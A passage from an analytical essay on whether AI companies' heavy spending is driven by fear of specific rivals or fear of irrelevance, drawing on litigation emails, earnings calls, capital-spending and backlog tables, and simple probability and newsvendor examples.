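| Jan 2026 | Dario Amodei, on a panel at Davos | China | China carries on while others slow down | Support for chip export controls | Rival |
| July 2026 | Pichai, to investors | None | None | Credit for returns on spending | Neither |

The table is an illustrative sample. It includes the best-known examples of each fear, and most of what executives write to each other never becomes public. Eight of the fifteen statements point only to a rival, but that 53 percent is not an estimate of the share of the race driven by rivalry.

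### Google and the founding of OpenAI

Altman's email to Musk on 25 May 2015 is close to a pure case of fear of a rival. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of court documents, includes the full text. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

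Part of this reasoning fits either fear, since Altman assumed that somebody would build AI whatever he did. But in 2015 only Google looked likely to do it. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time and that there was "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Google had credibly given up on AI in 2015, Altman would have lost his main argument for hurrying.

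Musk's testimony deserves less weight than Altman's email. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, so it helped him to describe that mission as a defence against Google. (A jury rejected the suit in May 2026; Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.) Altman wrote his email almost nine years before the lawsuit began, but he was writing to Musk, who already distrusted Google's AI work and whose help he wanted.

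In November 2015 Musk urged his co-founders to announce much more than $100 million in funding, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He suggested saying that it was starting with a $1 billion commitment. "This is real," he wrote in an email that Fortune (2024) quotes, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Although the $1 billion figure is a poor guide to what the founders could spend, it is good evidence of which companies they wanted to be compared with.

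Two years later the founders were negotiating who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. Sutskever, its research director, and Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis might use artificial general intelligence to create a dictatorship. They said OpenAI should therefore avoid a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. A pause at Google DeepMind would have relieved only part of their worry.

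They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. People rarely invent such a confession, so it is more credible than the surrounding talk of saving the world. In a single email, they expressed fear of a rival, a sense of mission and an ordinary hope of getting rich.

In December 2018 Musk put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant" at zero, according to *The Tech Emails Files*, an index of the exhibits. He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis". He expected OpenAI to be irrelevant because one competitor was so far ahead, and a pause by that competitor would have improved OpenAI's chances. Anyone sorting statements by keyword would file this one under fear of irrelevance and miss the rival's role in it.

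### How Microsoft's worry moved

GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, many of which show Microsoft's side. On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. He noted that Amazon's cloud division "seems to have sneaked in there". Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was trying to catch up with Amazon's. Within a year, Microsoft had won OpenAI over with an offer that Altman described as a donation of $50 million in computing.

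Fear of Amazon did not always persuade Microsoft to spend money, however. In 2017 OpenAI wanted far more computing power to train a system for the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft refused. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but would not "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI took the project to Google instead. Early in 2018 Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and speak badly of Azure, but he wasn't sure that preventing this was worth what OpenAI was asking.

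Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), he told Nadella and Gates that Microsoft had taken about six months to copy BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google had published the design, but Microsoft's infrastructure wasn't good enough to train the model faster. Google had already had the model for at least six months, so by Scott's count it had gained a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models.

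Microsoft could already see the results in Google's products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's automatic completion of sentences was getting "scarily good". Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be dismissive when AI labs were competing to play games, and that he was now "very, very worried". Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

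Among the documents from established companies, this is the best evidence for fear of a rival. Scott measured Google's lead in months and pointed to products where it was hurting Microsoft, and his readers acted on it. The result of the freezing test is slightly less clear. If Google had stopped all AI development that June, Bing and Outlook would have had time to catch up, but Microsoft would still have struggled to train a large language model. Scott was also impressed by OpenAI's ambition, as well as Google's.

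His other reasons may be in the redacted parts of the email. It is four pages long, and more than half of it was redacted when it became public, including the last two pages (Confino, 2024). It was released in the American government's antitrust case over Google's search business. The exhibit number, DX0680, suggests that the defence submitted it, and Google's lawyers would have liked an email in which Microsoft blamed its lag on its own infrastructure.

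Other people at Microsoft saw the investment differently. Gates wanted the company to build its own AI. Hood expected most of the money to come from OpenAI's use of Azure, and joked that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than other approaches. Microsoft's decision thus combined fear of Google with a technical judgement and a plan to sell more computing.

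By April 2022 Nadella was worried about OpenAI itself. "I don't want to be IBM and have OpenAI be Microsoft," he wrote to executives, in an email that Digital Today quotes from CNBC. IBM's first personal computer, launched in 1981, used an operating system from Microsoft. Microsoft kept the right to sell the software to other manufacturers and soon had more control over the platform than IBM did. In testimony in May 2026, GeekWire reports, Nadella said that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and its own AI teams.

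This email fits neither fear neatly. Nadella named one company, but he would have had the same problem with any sole supplier. If OpenAI had stopped its research, it would have been less likely to overtake Microsoft, but Microsoft would have lost the next generation of models it meant to build its products on.

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023 despite the danger. A memo to its board that month projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, though Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. Nadella also still feared rivals. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave and "go to our competition".

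In September 2025 Nadella told employees that some of Microsoft's biggest businesses "might not be as relevant going forward", a warning that involved no current competitor. Firstpost, citing The Verge, reports that he was "haunted" by the example of Digital Equipment Corporation, a once-leading computer maker that was slow to adopt a new type of processor and was bought by Compaq in 1998. Nadella was answering a question about Microsoft's changing culture after a year of large layoffs, and a threat to the whole company made those changes easier to defend.

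In Grove's "silver bullet test", executives name the one competitor they would eliminate if they could. Microsoft's would probably have named Amazon in 2015, Google in 2019 and perhaps OpenAI in 2022. By 2025 Nadella was describing a danger that would remain even if any one competitor disappeared. This account may be too neat, since it rests on four documents that became public through lawsuits and a leak, and Microsoft surely still worried about Google in 2025. But the documents are consistent with a company that at first faced a few identifiable threats and later a more general one.

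### The risk of underinvesting

On Alphabet's earnings call on 23 July 2024, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the hyperscalers might have built too much by the following year. Pichai replied that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). If Alphabet did build too much, he said, the infrastructure would last a long time and the company could use it across its own products. The same reasoning leads a newsvendor to stock extra papers when unsold copies would lose less money than missed sales.

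Pichai named no competitor. He worried about failing to be "at the front" during a major transition, which could partly reflect fear of rivals, because a company can be at the front only by being ahead of someone. Ruth Porat didn't name a competitor either when she said, on her last earnings call as finance chief, that businesses and governments that didn't focus on technological progress would "be left behind".

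Pichai was under some pressure to say something like this. Alphabet had just spent $13 billion on capital expenditure in three months, and he was speaking to people who advise investors on whether to keep their shares. An executive who says spending is necessary doesn't have to show how much it will earn.

Two years later, in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year on strong demand for AI. This is an argument from expected profit, not from fear of irrelevance or of rivals. His motive may not have changed, since a chief executive with customers waiting has less need to mention the danger of doing nothing.

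Search revenue had also grown, by 17 percent, so AI assistants had evidently not yet destroyed Google's main business. The figures don't show whether Alphabet's investment had protected it or the threat was smaller than Pichai had feared.

Zuckerberg was more explicit on the podcast *Access* in September 2025. He said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent "a couple hundred billion dollars", but that the risk was higher on the other side. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) notes that Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and operations through 2028, so Zuckerberg was prepared to risk wasting about a third of it. If a company planned for superintelligence in five years and it proved possible in three, he said, the company would be "out of position" for the most important technology in history. The deadline in his example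 depends on what is technically possible, and he mentioned no competitor who might get there first.

He also made two concessions he could have avoided. He thought a collapse like those that followed the railway and internet booms was "definitely a possibility", which would be unwelcome news to shareholders. He also acknowledged that Meta's survival didn't depend on AI succeeding, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money. These concessions make his fear more believable but also milder. If Meta was late, he expected it to miss the most valuable new products but not to go under.

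In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg explained why Meta gave away its Llama models. He wrote that building services within the limits Apple set on its phones had been a formative experience, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed technology again. Apple was a competitor, but it had no leading AI model, so a pause in its AI work wouldn't have eased his fear of depending on whichever company came to control access to the technology.

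Free models are a sensible answer to that fear, because nobody can control access to a technology everyone has. But they also take business from OpenAI, and the letter was partly an advertisement to persuade developers to build on Llama.

### Two code reds

In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams to AI products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said in an interview that he had not issued the alarm himself. ChatGPT had prompted the alarm, but Google feared for its search business, which any good chatbot could threaten. That threat would have remained even if OpenAI had stopped all its research, because ChatGPT was already free to use and Microsoft was about to put a similar chatbot into Bing.

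Altman's code red three years later fits fear of a rival better. Google had released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 to very good reviews. In a memo that soon reached the press, Altman told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. The memo is more convincing than a remark in an interview because OpenAI was losing money and was sacrificing a source of revenue by delaying advertising.

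OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks after the memo, so it must have started training the model long before Gemini 3 came out. The alarm may therefore have influenced what OpenAI's staff worked on and when they released it more than how fast the underlying technology advanced.

### Slowing down if the others do

Hassabis cautiously endorsed a pause by all competitors at Davos in January 2026, and Amodei agreed, saying, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh, who quote Amodei's remark, take the two answers to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

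The answers are weak evidence of which game this is, because players prefer a joint pause to a race in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. A person can sincerely want a pause and still be tempted to cheat on it. Amodei added that it would be hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". If each side needed enforcement as well as a way to check what the other was doing, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

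Amodei's "they" referred to geopolitical adversaries, above all China. He argued in the same discussion that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. His account, in which removing one rival would let the others slow down, is about as close as an executive has come to answering the freezing test in public.

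There are reasons to discount this argument. It supports the strict limits on chip exports that Anthropic had campaigned for. It also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, any of which could spoil a deal between Anthropic and Google. Neither speaker gave anything up by endorsing a pause, because nobody expected its conditions to be met soon.

Hassabis doesn't set Alphabet's budget either. He could be willing to stop while Pichai, who approves the data centres, still worried about underinvestment.

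### When models are interchangeable

Pichai said on the same July 2024 call that the leading models were "all kind of converging" on similar basic capabilities, and that the next step was to build useful products with them. Nadella has since gone further, promising to move beyond "zero-sum thinking and the winner-take-all hype" in an article described by The Decoder. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology in 2026, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company.

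An executive who believes that models are interchangeable has less reason to fear any one rival, because customers can get something nearly as good elsewhere. The belief's effect on fear of irrelevance depends on the company. Microsoft can offer other developers' models to its Office customers, so it can tolerate being some way behind with its own. Anthropic sells little besides its models. If they were easy to replace, any cheaper supplier could take its customers, and a pause by OpenAI would not help much.

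Microsoft also has a commercial reason to talk this way. It sells access to many developers' models and does best if customers see models as interchangeable and Microsoft's cloud as the place to run them. The Decoder notes the irony of such talk from a company with a long history of locking customers in.

Nadella appeared less relaxed about competition in 2023. When Altman consulted him about new directors for OpenAI, he objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He told the court that his objection was to their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He may have changed his mind about the competition since then, or he may just be describing it in a more appealing way.

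### Surveys of companies that buy AI

Surveys reach many more executives than court cases do, but most of those executives buy AI rather than develop it. In 2025, IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives in more than 30 countries, and 64 percent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Respondents said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected.

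The question covers technologies in general and doesn't specify whom a company might fall behind. A bank could agree with it because it fears a rival bank or because it expects customers to stop using banks. IBM also sells AI and consulting, so it benefits when executives hear that their peers are in a hurry.

A better question would still reveal little about developers. A bank can try an AI assistant for a few months and cancel it, while a developer orders data centres two years ahead. The bank's decision also has little effect on frontier AI capabilities.

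More importantly, a buyer's fear affects the developer through revenue. If a thousand companies pay for AI agents only because they are afraid of being left behind, a developer that builds a data centre to serve them is still after ordinary profit. The developer should be concerned about whether those customers will stay. Lazarus mentions an August 2025 MIT study in which 95 percent of companies' AI pilot projects had failed to produce a return. That figure is more than a year old, but customers who buy out of fear and see no return may eventually stop paying.

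### How much a private document proves

Ten of the fifteen statements in the table come from private emails or internal communications. Seven of those ten point to a rival alone, compared with one of the five public statements. Executives may fear their rivals in private and talk about irrelevance in public, but these counts don't establish that.

Another explanation may be that the private and public statements come from different periods. Six of the seven private statements about rivals are from 2015 to 2019, when there were few serious developers and Google was well ahead of the others. The public statements are all from 2024 or later, when there were many more developers. Internal documents also tend to become public years after they are written, so there are few recent ones to compare with the public remarks.

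Lawsuits also affect which private statements become public. GeekWire notes that the exhibits filed with Musk's case are a partial record, selected to support his claims. OpenAI published its own selection of emails in response. Both sides were arguing about why people had founded a competitor to Google, so it isn't surprising that Google comes up so often.

Google's private views are harder to find. For years it advised employees to avoid writing certain words about competition, and it let many internal chats be deleted automatically after a day. The judge in the search case criticised these practices in 2024. The lack of a Google email about fear of OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence that its executives weren't afraid.

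Internal documents may exaggerate fear of rivals, because a manager asking for money may get further by describing one dangerous competitor than by describing a vague change in the market. Earnings calls probably understate that fear. If Pichai had said that Alphabet was spending because OpenAI was, analysts would have asked whether Alphabet would cut back if OpenAI did. Saying that the whole industry is changing avoids the question. American securities law punishes false statements of fact, but an opinion about the risk of underinvesting would be very hard to prove false.

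An example with invented numbers shows how much these biases matter. Suppose an executive is equally likely to be driven by fear of irrelevance or fear of a rival. An executive who fears irrelevance would tell analysts that underinvesting is the greater risk 90 percent of the time, and one who fears a rival would say the same 60 percent of the time, because it sounds good. Hearing the statement then raises the chance that the executive fears irrelevance from 50 percent to only 60 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)).

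Suppose a randomly chosen internal memo names a dangerous competitor 60 percent of the time in a company that fears a rival, and 10 percent of the time in one that fears irrelevance. If one random memo names a competitor, the chance that the company fears a rival rises from 50 percent to 86 percent. But if lawyers search ten independent memos, they will almost certainly find one that names a competitor in the first company, and they will find one 65 percent of the time in the second. The memo they show the court then raises the chance only to about 61 percent, hardly more than the earnings call raised the chance that the company fears irrelevance. Scott's email deserves more weight, because Nadella gave it as his reason at the time and Microsoft committed $1 billion the following month.

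## What capital spending shows about motive

Capital spending is better evidence of how much a company wants to hurry than most of its executives' statements, because the company has to pay for what it builds. It is much weaker evidence of why the company is hurrying, since fear of irrelevance and fear of rivals can both lead it to build the same data centre. To learn about motive, one has to look at when companies raised their budgets, which companies didn't, and whether anything has made them reconsider.

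### Spending since 2022

The table shows capital spending in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, and those for 2026 are the forecasts they gave investors in October.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
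| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 245 | 410 | 720–740 |

The companies don't all count the same things as capital spending. Amazon's total includes warehouses, robots and satellites. Microsoft's and Meta's totals include finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so the table shows the sum of its quarters for each calendar year.

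*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion including finance leases, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion.

None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an estimate of $1.2 trillion for technology infrastructure spending in 2027. The same estimate puts 2026 at $790 billion, so it probably covers more than these four companies.

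Early forecasts have tended to be too low. Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion in 2025. By that October it expected to spend $91–93 billion, an increase Pichai attributed to customer demand, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). Its forecast for 2026 started at $175–185 billion and has since risen twice.

### Who raised spending, and when

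In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Alphabet's capital spending rose by less than 3 percent, and Amazon's and Meta's fell. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and main supplier of computing, was the only one of the four to spend much more. This suggests that the release didn't frighten OpenAI's competitors into acting at once.

The most surprising case is Meta, which planned in October 2022 to spend $34–39 billion in 2023. In February 2023, when the industry was talking about ChatGPT, Meta lowered the plan to $30–33 billion, and it ended up spending $28 billion.

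Part of the delay was unavoidable, because data centres take a year or two to build and Nvidia couldn't make enough chips in 2023. Amazon was also cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic, so its total doesn't show the change in what it was buying. A company could have been very frightened in December 2022 without its accounts showing much sign of it until 2024.

All four companies raised their spending by 40 to 83 percent in 2024 and by 56 to 84 percent in 2025. They would behave this way whether they were responding to the same news about demand, afraid of the same platform shift, or watching one another.

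The order in which the companies announce their budgets doesn't help identify their motives either. In October 2026, Meta reported its results on the 21st, Alphabet and Microsoft on the 28th, and Amazon on the 29th. Amazon could hardly have set its budget in response to what Alphabet had said the evening before.

Economists often use an event study to answer such questions, comparing what happens around a piece of news with what would have happened without it. To test fear of a rival, the news would have to concern only one developer's progress. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 looked like such an event, because a little-known competitor had suddenly come close to OpenAI's best public model. Within three weeks, Meta announced capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, all far more than in 2024.

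But DeepSeek had also reported a very low training cost, which suggested that anyone could build a good model cheaply, and cheaper AI may attract more customers. The companies had surely been preparing their budgets for months, too. So even this event doesn't show whether they were spending out of fear of DeepSeek or in the hope of selling more.

Recent demand evidently doesn't fully explain why capex grew faster at some companies than at others. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 39 percent at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Yet Amazon's capex more than doubled, while Microsoft's rose by about 30 percent, held back by late deliveries. A regression would also have trouble separating demand from fear, because there are only four companies and a few years of rapid growth to study.

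### Orders already signed

Customers have already ordered much of the computing capacity that cloud companies are building, so the ordinary pursuit of profit could explain much of the spending without fear of irrelevance or of rivals. These orders are part of a cloud company's backlog, which is the money customers have contracted to pay for services it has not yet delivered.

| Company | Backlog | At the end of | Change |
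|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | September 2026 | Up 73% in a year |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion | September 2026 | More than doubled in a year |
| Alphabet (Google Cloud) | $514 billion | June 2026 | Up from over $460 billion in March |

The first figure comes from Microsoft's quarterly results, *FY27 Q1*, and the second from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. The June figure for Google Cloud comes from FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, and the March figure from Capital Brief.

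The three backlogs add up to about $1.77 trillion, three times what these companies plan to spend in 2026. The comparison is loose because Microsoft's backlog includes software subscriptions such as Office, some contracts run into the 2030s, and the companies must also pay for electricity and staff out of this revenue. But if a customer has already agreed to rent a data centre for years, it is hard to attribute the decision to build it to panic.

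The companies also say they are short of capacity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said customers were "gobbling up" its AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them.

A supply shortage makes it harder to infer motive from spending. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, which Hood attributed partly to late deliveries by outside suppliers. If OpenAI's research had stopped that summer and Microsoft had become less anxious as a result, it would still have taken every building it could get. Its spending would have looked the same, though its waiting list might have become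 shorter.

The motives of the customers behind the backlog also matter. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that about 45 percent of its backlog, then $625 billion, came from OpenAI. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic signed because it feared OpenAI, then fear of a rival is still a reason the data centre gets funded, even though Microsoft earns an ordinary profit.

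If OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft were half for research and half for serving users, as its compute as a whole was in 2025, research would account for about $140 billion, or 22 percent of Microsoft's backlog in January. Some of that research would happen without any competition, but OpenAI also competes for the users that the other half serves. This rough figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of rivalry.

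Contracted demand thus explains why Microsoft and Amazon are building data centres more fully than it explains why the AI developers want so much computing so soon. It explains less of Alphabet's spending, because much of the company's new capacity goes to its own laboratory. When Alphabet presented its first forecast for 2026, its finance chief said most of the money would go to computing for Google DeepMind and for cloud customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Contracts with outside customers can't explain Meta's spending, because Meta had no cloud business when it made its plans.

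### Apple and Meta

Apple has spent between $9 billion and $13 billion a year on capital projects since 2022. Its capital spending was 3 percent of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, compared with 36 percent at Meta that year.

Apple has plenty to lose in a platform shift. It earns commissions on apps and sells phones partly because of the apps that run on them. If people asked an assistant to book their flights and order their food, they might care less about apps and phones. If potential losses determined spending, Apple should be one of the biggest spenders.

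Apple instead rents the technology from Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Google's Gemini models would become the basis of Apple's own AI, including Siri. Bloomberg had reported a price of about $1 billion a year, less than Meta's capital spending over three days.

Renting an AI model suits Apple better than it would suit most companies because Apple controls the iPhone. In 2022 Google paid Apple $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari. If Google demanded a much higher price for Gemini, Apple could put another developer's model on its phones. Apple has that option only if several developers sell good models, so it benefits from the AI race while spending little on it.

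Meta has no phone of its own to give it bargaining power, and its earlier trouble with Apple's rules is part of Zuckerberg's case for building his own models. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, reports that Zuckerberg said he had approved an AI programme of $100–200 billion before anyone could show that it would work. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50–60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run. Meta has designed its Louisiana campus to grow to five gigawatts. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

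Meta is also less able than Amazon to recover the cost of building too much. Under the newsvendor rule, a company builds for the 90th percentile of its demand forecast if a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 100. Amazon could rent out an unused unit, recover 70 and lose 30, while Meta would recover only 10 and lose 90. To justify building for the 90th percentile, Amazon would have to expect to lose 270 on each missing unit, and Meta 810. If Meta builds for as high a percentile as Amazon does, it must either expect to lose far more from a shortage or be more willing to take risks.

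Fear of irrelevance would explain such a belief well. Fear of one particular rival wouldn't, because Meta has kept spending while several competitors were ahead of it. In July 2026 its newest model still lagged behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in most tasks, as Tangermann (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly*, notes. A pause by any one of the three would have left Meta with two others to catch. (It released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October.)

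There are more ordinary explanations for Meta's spending. Meta says AI improves its existing business, and its revenue grew 26 percent in the third quarter. Zuckerberg told the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that he wanted to control the whole chain from chips to products more "to be able to build the best things" than to own a platform. He also holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can take risks that might get other chief executives fired.

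Meta is now also reducing what a surplus of computing capacity would cost it. Wallace reports that it is building a cloud business to sell computing, and Zuckerberg confirmed the plan in the summer. For now, Meta seems to need more capacity, since Amazon (2026) lists it among the customers that signed new agreements with AWS.

The comparison covers only two companies, which differ in much besides their dependence on others, and Apple may be making a mistake. Christensen's theory predicts that a very profitable phone maker would pay too little attention to a new technology. Still, Apple's budget shows that a company can face a platform shift without joining the race for the frontier. Meta seems to have joined because it can't buy the technology from someone else as safely as Apple can. If so, Meta's fear of irrelevance is largely a fear of dependence, and a guaranteed supply of good models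 might slow Meta down more than a pause by OpenAI would.

### Shares in competitors

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Documents in the American case against Google's search business showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic early in 2025. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised that October. These holdings have changed as the developers raised more money, but they show that large technology companies have taken stakes in AI developers.

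Alphabet's shares in Anthropic look like insurance, because if Anthropic's assistant takes Google's search users, Alphabet at least owns part of Anthropic. But the shares would offset only part of the loss. If Alphabet lost 100 and Anthropic's value rose by 200, a 14 percent holding would gain 28. If the users went to OpenAI or to a free Chinese model instead, it would gain nothing. A holding in one developer insures only against that developer's success, so to insure against irrelevance, Alphabet would need shares in most of the likely winners.

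Owning a stake in a rival should also weaken the fear of that rival. If a prize of 100 goes to either Alphabet or Anthropic, Alphabet gets 100 if it wins and 14 through its stake if it loses, so winning is worth 86 more than losing, rather than 100 more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would lower enmity from 1 to 0.86. That would help a little, but it would do nothing about Alphabet's race with OpenAI.

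The same investments also look like a way of financing customers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Sellers of expensive equipment have long lent money to customers who couldn't otherwise afford it, and a seller can do this without fearing the customer.

A company's choice of which developers to invest in can help decide between the two explanations. A company that wanted insurance would choose the developers most likely to take its business, while one that financed customers would choose those that rent its computing. Google bought shares in Anthropic, which uses Google's chips, and not in OpenAI, which arguably threatens search more. This favours the customer-finance explanation, but Google may not have been able to invest in OpenAI, whose founders started it to keep Google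 from dominating AI.

The size of the investments also suggests that they were customer finance. Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic is less than two weeks of its planned capex for 2026. If Amazon had been insuring itself against a serious threat, one might expect it to have bought more while Anthropic was small and cheap.

Amazon also doesn't seem to expect a single winner. According to 鲍, Jassy thinks six to eight comparable frontier models will exist in two or three years, and that most companies will use several of them. AWS already sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. An executive with this view has little reason to fear any one model developer, yet Amazon has the largest budget. Jassy says Amazon must invest to keep its leadership, presumably over other cloud companies. This suggests a fear of rivals, namely Microsoft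 and Google, which compete with Amazon for customers who rent computing. That competition would continue even if companies paused training frontier models.

### Budgets since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of leading AI labs endorsed slower development. If fear of rivals drove the spending, and executives believed their rivals would slow down, budgets should have fallen. The table compares forecasts of 2026 capital spending, in billions of dollars, from before and after that date.

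| Company | January or February | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

The midpoint of the combined capital spending forecast fell from $732.5 billion in July to $730 billion in October. Meta raised the lower end of its range, and Microsoft lowered its forecast because of late deliveries. Neither company attributed its change to slower AI development. Alphabet told analysts that it still expected a significant increase in 2027.

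The budgets are not evidence that the endorsements were insincere or that fear of rivals was never very important, because the budgets would probably have looked much the same if the endorsements had been completely sincere.

By the end of September the four companies had spent more than $515 billion of their capital budgets for the year, and they must have ordered much of the rest. They have also committed some of their spending for later years. At the end of the third quarter, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations. These run past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. They cover energy and inventory as well as data centres, but together they are more than five times Alphabet's capex for 2026.

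The endorsements were also not binding. Suppose an executive thought there was a 10 percent chance that competitors would really slow down, and would cut the budget by 20 percent if they did. The expected cut would be 2 percent, less than the width of Alphabet's forecast range. An executive who could still cancel orders later would have no reason to cut anything yet.

Pacing and capital spending aren't closely connected. Pacing limits how quickly AI systems become more capable, not how many people use the existing ones, so a lab could keep a promise to slow down without cancelling any data centres. If OpenAI stopped training better models tomorrow, for example, it could use the freed chips to serve customers who are now waiting.

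How the labs use their chips would be better evidence. If they had begun to pace themselves, they should be using a smaller share of their compute for research and starting their largest training runs later. Decisions about sites that won't open until 2028 would also help, because companies can still abandon the sites at low cost. The companies' forecasts for 2027, normally given in late January or February, will be somewhat more useful than those for 2026.

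### Pressure from investors

For years the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of earnings, but this is becoming harder. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after capex. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined twelve-month total fell from $209 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $62 billion a year later. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capex equalled 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

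Companies that need outside money have to care what investors think, and investors have become less patient. When Alphabet raised its forecast in July 2026, its shares fell 5.7 percent after adjusting for the wider market, according to FN2, even though its profit beat expectations. Meta's shares lost more than 11 percent in five days that month. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in late trading after its October results. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that investors were worried about the cash the company was using. None of the three lowered its planned spending in response, and Meta raised the bottom of its range again three months later.

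If executives keep spending on AI while their shares fall, that is evidence against the idea that they spend mainly to please the stock market. It is weaker evidence about whether they fear rivals or irrelevance. They may fear either one more than investors do, or they may know more about next year's orders.

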